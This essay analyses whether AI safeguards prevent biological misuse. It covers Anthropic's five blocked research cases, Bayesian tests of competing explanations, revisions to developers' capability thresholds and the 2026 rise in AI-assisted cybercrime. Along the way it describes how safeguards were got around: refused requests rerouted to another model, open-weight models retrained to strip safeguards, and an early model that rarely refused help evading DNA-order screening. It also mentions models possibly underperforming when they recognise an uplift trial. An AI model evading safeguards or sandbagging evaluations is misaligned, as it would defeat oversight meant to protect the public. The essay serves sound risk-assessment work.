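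The number of users a developer blocks is no guide to the number of attacks it prevents unless somebody can also estimate those users' intentions, their chances of success and their access to other sources. Suppose a developer blocks 10,000 users in a year, and one in 1,000 of them, or ten people, wants to cause mass death. If one in 100 of those ten would have succeeded with the answers and failed without them, the expected number of attacks is 0.1. If half of them could have used another source, the developer has prevented 0.05 attacks, or one every 20 years. If one in ten of the blocked users had wanted mass death, the same blocks would have prevented five attacks a year.

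Researchers can most easily check whether blocked users could have found the same help elsewhere. They could give a sample of blocked requests to the best freely available models and have biologists judge the answers. Laboratory trials provide some evidence about who could complete an attack, but a user's intent is much harder to establish.

There is better evidence that safeguards block requests in the first place. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a general way past its biological filters, and more than 100 try in an average month. The company had predicted that effective, publicly known ways past the filters would exist on at most 10–20% of days. By February 2026, it had not learned of any for over six months, although it took longer than it had hoped to fix weaknesses that testers found privately. This is a fairly severe test with a prediction made in advance, but Anthropic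 was judging its own product and could not count methods it never heard of.

There is less evidence about the industry as a whole. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, find that attempts to get past safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate. They describe the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as limited and note that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Many safeguards meant for biology have not been thoroughly tested.

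### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of what happens after a block. It covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes five cases of scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons.

| Research | What the filters did | Help the researchers got |
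|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful, at a military institute | Blocked requests for help with a grant application | Later editing help from Claude; another company's model received the refused requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Weeks of help from weaker models, mostly clerical |
| How the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
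| Designing molecules based on venoms, mainly as medicines | Mostly did not block it | Help with a catalogue and a design program |
| Redesigning toxins | Mostly did not block it | Help with the research and with progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts but does not assert that anyone intended harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz, reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it does not know whether the chikungunya work "was meant to be weaponised". Safeguards prevented an attack only if someone intended one, and nobody has established that intent in any of the five cases.

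It is also unclear whether Claude's help would have been decisive. These were working scientists with institutional support, who need a chatbot less than amateurs do, and the bird flu researcher's group probably already had the virus.

Several of them also had other sources of help. The chikungunya request would normally have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests that Claude refused to another company's model. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered. The operator was back within days of the ban.

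The bird flu case comes closest to a controlled comparison because the same researcher, working on the same project, could use weak models but not strong ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got substantially less help as a result. This is evidence that the filters limited the help, but not that they changed what the researcher did in the laboratory.

In the last three cases, the filters let the work through largely because Anthropic built them for a different purpose, to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic power. None of the five cases involves such a novice. Such novices may be rare, may have given up, or may be using other models, or Anthropic may have chosen not to describe them.

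Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work is. Its separate search of 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states is more useful for that. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic did not say how many of the rest gave cause for concern.

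### How others read the cases

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel takes the report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. (The initiative is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) He also writes that the risks remain manageable "precisely because" companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards. Anthropic's cases do not establish that safeguards are the reason. They show that people got around the company's access rules and that its filters stopped some of the requests. If the scientists were doing legitimate work, the risks might have been just as manageable without the filters.

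Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic does not claim to know that these people were weapons developers.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from the report whether or how the research was related to a weapons programme. He said that all the viruses and toxins are current public health concerns and that armies study diseases to protect their own troops. To judge a case, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution's funding and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An unnamed expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the help their American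 and European colleagues already get.

The sceptics have the stronger argument so far. Scientists in a blocked region have reason to evade the block whether they are making a weapon or a vaccine, so the evasion is nearly as likely either way and is only weak evidence of weapons work. The researcher in the fifth case also asked Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports, which is somewhat more suspicious but could still be ordinary secrecy in a government programme.

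### Why neither quiet years nor an attack settles it

Supporters of safeguards can say that the safeguards are working if no attack happens, and that they need to be stronger if one does. Either answer may be sensible, but if someone is ready to give both, no record of attacks can count as evidence against their explanation.

This is possible because the explanation combines two claims, that the danger without safeguards is great and that the safeguards stop most of it. Years without an attack are evidence against the first claim and for the second, while an attack has the opposite effect. The table uses the invented numbers above, for an onlooker who starts by giving each combination a 25% probability.

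| Catastrophes expected in two years without safeguards | Share the safeguards stop | Chance of two quiet years | Onlooker's probability after two quiet years | Onlooker's probability after at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 67% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | None | 2% | 1% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 38% | 1% |
| 0.1 | None | 90% | 35% | 7% |

The top row shows the probability of the safeguard explanation, which would rise from 25% to 26% if the two years are quiet and fall to 23% if they are not, so either result would barely change it. Twenty quiet years would reduce it to about 1%, because even safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten should have let something through by then. But a supporter could still keep the explanation by claiming that safeguards stop 999 attempts in 1,000.

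In this example, the onlooker starts out 50% confident that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts. Two quiet years raise that confidence to 64%, and a catastrophe lowers it to 24%. Anyone who counts the quiet years as evidence that the safeguards work has to count a catastrophe as evidence that they don't. After an attack, they may still be right to demand stronger safeguards, but they should be much less sure that the old ones had been working.

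### Open-weight models as a comparison

A better test is whether attacks occur once people can get the same capability without the safeguards. If a company's filters have been stopping would-be attackers, those attackers should be able to proceed once an open-weight model is equally capable. Years without attacks after that would count against the explanation.

The test may already have begun. Anthropic first required its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. If that gap has not widened, open-weight models matched Opus 4 in general ability by about May 2026.

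How much we can learn from years without a catastrophe depends on how many attacks the safeguards were supposedly stopping. In the example with 200 would-be attackers, we should expect two catastrophes a year once they have an unprotected model, and the chance of a year with none is only 14%. With five would-be attackers, that chance is 95%. A single year without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence for the smaller group, by about seven to one. But the forecasters' estimates with and without safeguards are so low and so close together that we would need centuries without a catastrophe to tell them apart.

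Supporters could reasonably object that general ability is not the same as ability in biology. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models, a method Bengio and colleagues consider promising. OpenAI reported that its open-weight models of August 2025 did not reach its threshold for high capability even after deliberate retraining for misuse. Researchers can settle this objection by giving open-weight models the same biological tests that led companies to protect their closed models.

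Supporters might also say that attackers need time, or that only models more capable than Opus 4 are dangerous. Both may be true, but closed models will probably stay ahead of open-weight ones, so someone could say every year that the open-weight models are not yet capable enough. To make the comparison a test, supporters would have to say beforehand how capable the open-weight models must be and how long to wait for an attack.

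Bengio and colleagues describe a related idea, "marginal risk", which is how much releasing an open-weight model adds to the risk from existing models and technologies. It has the same difficulty as A₀, since someone has to estimate what would have happened without the release. They also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds only a little.

### Differences between companies and dates

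Protections differ between companies partly because they are voluntary. Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to build its biological filter. These differences may be bad for security, but they allow comparisons between companies.

Anthropic's history is hard to use to test whether safeguards stopped attacks. The company introduced stronger filters in May 2025 together with a more capable model, and left them off weaker models such as Sonnet 4. If dangerous use stayed level after that date, the filters might have offset an increase in danger from the new model, or neither the filters nor the model might have had much effect. The year-2000 comparison had the same flaw, since the countries that depended most on computers also spent the most on preparing for the bug.

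A fairer test would compare two models that are about equally good at biology and available at the same time, but have safeguards of different strength. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but researchers could count serious plots in which police recovered the plotters' chats with the models. If plots that relied on the model with weaker safeguards were no more common and got no further than the others, that would be evidence against the explanation.

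If a company with stronger safeguards had fewer attackers than its competitor, the difference would be hard to interpret, because attackers who meet a refusal may switch to the competitor's model. The total number of attacks would then stay the same. To show that safeguards prevent attacks rather than just move them, researchers would need to find that the total fell when all the widely used models became harder to misuse.

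Anthropic thinks attackers could fairly easily get lasting help from most current models that lack filters like its own. If any of those models could have given an attacker enough help to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's filters cannot be the reason none has happened, because the attacker could have used that model instead. If none of them could, then at most the few best models could have, and the filters on those may have helped prevent a catastrophe.

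### Defences outside the models

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie "downstream of models", because a request is often harmful only in a context the model cannot see. A chatbot that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is advertising a product or running a scam. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that safeguards in the model can slow down casual attackers. For biological weapons, they would focus on controlling purchases and screening orders, and they expect measures that work against existing bioterrorism to work against AI-assisted bioterrorism too.

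This suggests a different version of the safeguard explanation, in which the attacks were stopped mainly by defences outside AI. For example, a company that checks DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whichever model advised the buyer. Years without a catastrophe while capable open-weight models were available would therefore be evidence against the version based on model safeguards, but not against this one.

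Screening by DNA companies, one of the outside defences, probably did not stop many determined buyers, since nearly all the companies in the study that Amodei cites filled a dangerous order. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most outside defences work against AI-related threats, and call current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

Some outside defences can be ruled out as explanations for the absence of catastrophes so far. Outbreak detection and vaccine stockpiles limit the harm after somebody has released a pathogen. They could explain the absence only if health officials had contained an AI-assisted release, and there is no known case of that.

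Safeguards on purchases are also easier to test than a chatbot's refusals. Governments can place hidden test orders every year and publish how many get through. When a company refuses a real order, police can trace the buyer through the name, address and payment. They may learn what the buyer wanted, how far the laboratory work had got, and whether another supplier had already sent the same DNA.

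## The explanation that the attacks are still to come

The not-yet explanation is that attacks will follow, after a delay L, once AI capability passes some level T. It sounds like the easiest of the four explanations to check, because people can wait to see whether attacks happen, but it is less clear how long they would have to wait.

### A threshold and a delay

If AI reaches T on a certain date, an attack is due by that date plus L. If none comes by then, a supporter can reply that AI had not really reached T or that L is longer than they thought. For example, someone might set T at the level of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and L at one year. No attack came by May 2026. They could then raise L to three years, which moves the deadline to May 2028, or raise T to the level of the best models of June 2026, which moves it to June 2027. If an attack came early, they could say that T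 was lower or L shorter than they had supposed. As long as supporters can freely revise both T and L, the explanation is consistent with an attack on any date and with no attack up to any date, so no observation could refute it.

A fairer version treats L as the average wait, in years, for an attack once AI has passed T, because nobody expects attacks to arrive on schedule. The Poisson formula then gives a probability of e^(−n/L) that no attack happens in the first n years.

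| Average delay after AI passes T | No attack in 1 year | No attack in 3 years | No attack in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 61% | 22% | 8% |
| 10 years | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 50 years | 98% | 94% | 90% |

Five years without an attack would be strong evidence against an average delay of two years, but very weak evidence against one of 50 years. The explanation is therefore testable if its supporters specify both the average delay and T.

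Suppose instead that they are sure the average delay is two years, but only 50% confident that AI has passed T. After five years without an attack, they should be about 8% confident that it had. This reasoning is correct, but it leaves their belief that capable AI leads to attacks unchanged, because it only lowers their confidence that AI was capable. To prevent this, somebody has to decide whether AI has passed T using a measurement that does not depend on attacks, such as a laboratory trial.

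T also has to describe AI that attackers can use. A model with effective filters doesn't help them, so time should be counted from when an open-weight model reaches the level, or from when attackers find a reliable way past the filters.

### What Amodei told the Senate in 2023

The warning that people most often treat as overdue is Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he reported that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps of a biological attack that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models then available supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in "2-3 years", he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", unless there were "appropriate guardrails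 and mitigations". He said this would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

He forecast that a capability would arrive between July 2025 and July 2026, not that attacks would happen, so the lack of an attack by July 2026 does not refute him. His spoken testimony was easier to misread. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he told the senators that such systems would be "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". The quoted sentence does not mention guardrails, but it is still about what people would be able to do.

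We can check whether the capability arrived on time, even with the condition about guardrails, because developers test versions of their models without them. In June 2026, Anthropic published such tests of Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced chatbot user, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The model helped most with delivery and least with acquisition and production, and every plan had at least one critical gap. This evidence suggests that AI had filled in many of the missing pieces by the deadline, but not all of them.

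A milder forecast in the same testimony was more accurate. Amodei said that AI might become much better at science and engineering within two to three years, and Mythos 5 later matched top performers from the American job market at designing RNA sequences.

How much the stronger forecast should count against Amodei depends on what probability he meant by "substantial", and he gave no number. If he meant 25%, the miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.95, or 0.79, relative to a sceptic who had put the chance at 5%, which is only weak evidence against him. If he meant 75%, the ratio is 0.26.

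### From capability to attacks

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei did write about attacks. He thinks one need not come as soon as it is widely possible, but is a serious risk over "a few years", which gives a rough value for L. The starting point is much vaguer, because no particular test result marks when an attack becomes "widely possible". He also warns near the beginning that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", so nobody can score the claim. The experts surveyed in 2025, by contrast, attached a probability to a particular year.

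Amodei's prediction could easily be made testable by defining its terms. Suppose "widely possible" means the end of 2026, "a few years" means three, and a "serious risk" is 30%, while a sceptic puts the risk at 1%. If no attack came by the end of 2029, Amodei would have given that outcome a probability of 0.70 and the sceptic 0.99, a ratio of 0.71. That would be modest evidence against Amodei's estimate, but many times stronger than the evidence that a single year without an attack provides against the forecasters' higher estimates.

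In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI's risks to cybersecurity had arrived and that biological risks "may soon follow". The first of the three statements concerned what AI could do, the second how often people would use it to kill, and the third a general kind of risk. Because they concern different things, it is unclear whether any forecast was pushed back, though reading them in order might suggest that the danger is always just ahead.

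### The thresholds that developers publish

The capability thresholds that AI companies publish are the closest thing to a value for T. An outsider could start counting the time until an attack when a model crosses one of these thresholds, if the threshold were precise and did not change, although a company whose model crosses one has not itself predicted an attack.

The first problem is that the thresholds are imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that every current biological threshold uses a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to say how much help is too much, which leaves developers to use their judgement. The "High" biology level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers help that lets novices create biological or chemical threats. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean 0.01% of novices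 or all of them. GovAI thinks roughly 20 million science graduates have enough money for an attack, so in that group the level could mean helping anywhere from 2,000 people to all 20 million.

OpenAI's models have been near this level for a long time. The company said in June 2025 that they were approaching it, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and six months later it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp". In the meantime, it had begun applying the protections for the High level as a precaution. This is sensible for safety, but it means we can't infer when the capability arrived from when the protections began. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, OpenAI now also sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into tiers.

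Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often and documented the changes better. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, ends with a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023. The table lists the changelog's main entries on testing and biology, along with the release of Claude Opus 4.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
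| October 2024 | Stopped fixing its tests in advance, and required an argument that each model is far enough from the thresholds | The most accurate tests change too often |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Gave Opus 4 the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) without establishing that it had crossed the threshold | It could no longer clearly rule out the risk |
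| February 2026 | Stopped defining future safety levels, and set one threshold for known weapons and one for novel weapons | Fixed lists of protections were too rigid |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons | The new wording fits the feared scenario better |

Anthropic called the May 2025 step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*). Under its old promise, the company would have had to define ASL-4 by then. Transformer noted that ASL-4 still had no official definition in early 2026, and the February rewrite then made one unnecessary.

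### Learning or postponing

A developer that revises a threshold may have learned something or may just be delaying. To tell the difference, it helps to ask what finding prompted the change and whether outsiders can check the new threshold as easily as the old one.

The October 2024 change passes the first test because Anthropic had spent a year discovering that its model tests went out of date, which is a good reason to stop specifying them in advance. But it fails the second because nobody outside the company can easily tell whether a model is "far enough" from a threshold.

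Anthropic's March 2025 update looks more like postponement. The company explained it as a change in how to organise thresholds and cited no discovery about biological risk. The update also removed a deadline less than two months before Anthropic released a model that needed ASL-3. But it added a threshold for AI that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, so the company did not leave everything beyond ASL-3 undefined.

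The May 2026 rewording is the hardest to judge. It raised the amount of help the AI must provide and lowered the amount of damage the weapon must do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), an AI met the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the AI has to replace a kind of expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic calls this change a clarification.

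In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel bioweapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds very much like significant help, so Mythos 5 may have met the old requirement on help, though perhaps not the one on damage. Someone using the threshold as T could therefore have started counting from June under the old wording but not under the new one.

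Anthropic did not use the rewording to relax its safeguards. It released the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biological research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company has also committed to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do. This is defensible as safety practice, but less useful to someone who wants a fixed point from which to measure a delay.

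*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, although people easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". If so, outsiders who want a stable T should save one version of the policy and keep scoring new models against it, even if Anthropic revises the policy again.

They would also want someone other than the developer to do the scoring. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1, the next version, to be above the threshold for known weapons and below the one for novel weapons, again with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, based on the public evidence, that the model is below the novel-weapons threshold, but objects that this judgement may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no outside check.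 *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding smaller steps between the thresholds, each tied to a particular bottleneck that AI has reduced. These steps would probably be easier to measure than whether AI can replace a world-class specialist.

### Earlier forecasts of catastrophic terrorism

Warnings that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction long predate chatbots. Amodei quotes one from 2000, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put new kinds of abuse "widely within reach of individuals or small groups". Joy gave no date for this in the passage. About 25 years later, no small group had carried out an attack on the scale he feared, and Amodei could still cite the warning as sound.

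Other forecasters did set dates. In his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not if the world stayed on its course at the time. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 security specialists, whose average estimate was a 29% chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The congressional commission's "more likely than not" forecast of 2008 ran to the end of 2013. No nuclear attack happened in any of these periods, and no known biological attack caused mass casualties.

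These three forecasts covered overlapping years and drew on the same fears, so their failures are not independent. The average answer in Lugar's survey was a 29% chance, which means the event would not happen about seven times in ten, so its absence counts little against that answer. It counts more against the forecasts by Allison and the commission.

The commission's forecast also contained a condition and an ambiguous term, either of which can protect a claim from being refuted. The condition was that the world did not act urgently, but in January 2010 the commission itself gave the US government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. A defender would have trouble crediting the lack of attacks to that part of the government's work. The ambiguous term was "weapon of mass destruction". In April 2013, federal prosecutors applied it to the homemade bombs that killed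 three people at the Boston Marathon when they charged one of the bombers. The commission was writing about nuclear and biological weapons, so Boston clearly doesn't count as a success for the forecast, but the charge shows why a forecast needs to define the event as well as the date.

This record is a reason to distrust confident short deadlines. But the commission was more worried that biologists would become terrorists than that terrorists would learn biology, and the warnings about AI reverse this. If AI supplies expertise that terrorists lacked in 2008, the earlier failures are weaker evidence against the new warnings than they first appear. Supporters of the not-yet explanation who make this reply should say when the effects of the new source of expertise should begin to show, just as sceptics who change their objection should say what would refute the new one.

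### The cybercrime that did arrive

In May 2025, people were asking why they had seen so little AI-enabled cybercrime after years of expert warnings. Answering that the attacks were still to come would have sounded like an excuse.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

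So a claim that attacks are still to come can be right, and the sceptics who took the quiet of early 2025 as proof that the danger was imaginary were wrong. But they were partly right. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

The cyber case does not give a value of L that can be applied elsewhere, because one rise in crime cannot determine both a threshold and a delay. If T was the level of the models behind the attacks that Amodei mentions, at least eight months passed before the marked rise. If it was the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed security experts in the spring of 2026, the delay was roughly half a year. If it was the level of a cheap open model good enough for ordinary criminals, the delay may have been a few weeks.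 The attackers' choice of tools somewhat favours the last reading, and with it the idea that the delay begins when a capability becomes widely available.

### Why biology may not follow the same course

Many people were already willing to carry out cyberattacks before AI improved. Steph Batalis, the Georgetown researcher, told Transformer that there is a "huge sample size" of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With fewer attackers, the first success is likely to take longer. In an invented example, if each would-be attacker had a 1% chance per month of succeeding once a good enough model was available, ten thousand attackers would produce about 100 successes in the first month. Five attackers would take 20 months on average to produce their first success, or nearly 17 years if the chance were a tenth as high.

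An AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack, see within minutes whether it worked, and try again at almost no cost. A biological attack, by contrast, includes months of physical work that a chatbot can only advise on, and a failed attempt can use up money and attract the police. Cyberattacks can also make money, which gives ordinary criminals a motive.

Capability is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that cybersecurity had relatively clear warning signs and a better-defined threshold for danger. Testers can run an AI-written exploit against real software and see whether it works. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would do what the model predicted, so it based its judgement on experts' opinions of them.

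These differences all suggest a longer and less predictable delay in biology. Such a delay would help the not-yet explanation account for the absence of attacks so far, but it also makes that absence less informative, since many years without an attack would be likely whether the explanation is right or wrong. SecureBio warns that if biological capability is harder to observe, the world may get less notice than it did with cyberattacks, and improvising a response would be far more dangerous.

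The rise in 2026 was also in ordinary cybercrime, which falls well short of a misuse catastrophe. Amodei himself thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks. A similar rise in biological misuse would mean more poisonings, more abandoned laboratories and more failed attempts to grow a pathogen. Anyone who cites cybercrime as a precedent should expect these before a catastrophe, and can say how many they expect and by when.

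## Testing the four explanations against the same observations

An observation may fit several explanations equally well, which is easy to miss when considering them one at a time. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a method for this problem and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each hypothesis. Heuer compares weak evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not much about which illness it is. According to Dhami (2019), the method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

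Heuer's analysts mostly fill in the table with evidence they already have. For the four explanations, it is better to fill it in before the observations are made, because nobody yet knows which answers will favor the explanation they prefer.

### Seven possible observations

In the table, "expected" means the observation is likely if the explanation is true, and "damaged" means it is unlikely. "Survives if" introduces the additional assumption that would make the observation unsurprising. The table uses each explanation in its usual form, without numbers or dates.

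| Observation | Obstacle | Low demand | Safeguard | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five more years without a catastrophe while open-weight models pass today's best | Expected | Expected | Survives if defences outside the models stopped the attacks | Survives if attackers need longer |
| A catastrophe aided by a guarded model | Damaged | Survives if the attacker was a rare exception | Damaged | Expected |
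| A catastrophe aided by an open-weight model | Damaged | Survives if the attacker was a rare exception | Expected | Expected |
| A trial in which AI helps novices greatly in the laboratory | Survives if materials or release are the real barrier | Survives if the newly capable people are unwilling | Expected | Expected |
| A sharp rise in disrupted biological plots | Survives if the plots were failing anyway | Damaged | Expected | Expected |
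| A major developer drops its biological filters and nothing changes | Expected | Expected | Damaged | Survives if attackers need longer |
| A mass-casualty biological attack without AI | Survives if the attackers were experts | Survives if the attackers were a rare exception | Survives if AI safeguards only stop people who need AI | Survives if AI-aided attacks follow |

None of the seven observations counts against the not-yet explanation. Heuer advises analysts to look mainly for evidence against each hypothesis, and says the one with the least against it is probably the most likely. Here that rule would favour the not-yet explanation whatever happened. The rule is sound only if every hypothesis could have failed, because no evidence can count against a hypothesis too vague to rule anything out.

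### Quiet years and attacks

By some measures, open-weight models are already capable enough that the test of whether years pass without a catastrophe has begun. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on OpenAI's test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper reported that the website Hugging Face had about 7,000 models that people had retrained specifically to remove safeguards.

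Supporters of the safeguard explanation could answer that developers can keep dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested such filtering on models that work with proteins. The filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but further training could restore what it had removed. The reply therefore holds only if would-be attackers cannot retrain a model. "Today's best" also has to mean the models of December 2026, or the standard will change every year.

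A catastrophe would provide more evidence, but people would dispute which model helped and how much. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), which Casper co-wrote, ends with nine "falsifiable predictions" about such an attack. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper predicted that a very large attack would probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so his prediction could be tested long before a misuse catastrophe.

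The prediction fails only if the attacker used a well-safeguarded closed model. Somebody has to grade the models' safeguards before an attack, because afterward people may be inclined to say that any model that helped was poorly safeguarded. Each model also needs a separate grade for each weapon. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the federal investigators' report of November 2026 produced viable attack plans. Those chatbots might have inadequate safeguards for bombs and still have strong filters for biology.

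Supporters of the obstacle explanation could also say that the attacker did not need the AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed rules on several incidents, including a real near miss in which nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI and the accused already knew some toxicology. In a case like that, it would be too strong to call the obstacle explanation "damaged". The attacker's chat logs and earlier training would help more than the death toll in deciding between the explanations.

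### Trials, plots and filters

What "large uplift" means depends on which tasks a trial tested. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), AI made novices about four times as accurate, but all the tasks were on computers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that AI helps a great deal with information, substantially with design, and to a low and uncertain degree with the whole process. Zhang's result therefore does little to weaken the obstacle explanation for supporters who had always placed the barrier in the laboratory. If a laboratory trial showed large uplift and they then moved the barrier to materials or release, that would be a much larger concession.

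What a trial can detect also depends on its comparison group. Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, ran a small trial comparing how much its model Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the result as one input to a judgement about how much releasing Beam would add to existing risk. The comparison is sensible for that purpose, but if both models helped novices by the same large amount, the trial would find no difference.

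*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may perform worse if it recognises that it is in an uplift trial. Supporters of the not-yet explanation could use this to dismiss any trial that finds little benefit, so they should say beforehand how to check whether the model recognised the test.

A rise in disrupted plots would count against the low-demand explanation only if it came from more people plotting rather than from more searching. Anthropic blocked misuse that "could have supported biological weapons", according to the headline of Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. If cases like these counted as plots, the total would rise whenever a developer searched its records more thoroughly. A useful count would require evidence of intent and allow for how hard police and developers were looking.

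Models have more than one layer of protection, so dropping the filters may leave other safeguards in place. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with its separate biological filters turned off. An early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, although earlier OpenAI models had refused with their filters off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. If a developer dropped only the separate filters and nothing changed, supporters of the safeguard explanation could reasonably credit the refusals trained into the model, so a test of that explanation would have to remove both layers. Even then, the result would show little if attackers could already get the same help from another company's unguarded model.

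A mass-casualty attack carried out without AI would do little to distinguish between the four explanations. It would count somewhat against low demand, because such an attack is more likely if many people want to carry one out. It would also show that the practical obstacles can be overcome, which supporters of the obstacle explanation have never denied.

### Five quiet years in numbers

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the rule for this kind of update as R = P × L, where R is the revised odds between two hypotheses, P is the odds before the evidence, and L is the likelihood ratio. If the odds start out even, the revised odds equal the likelihood ratio.

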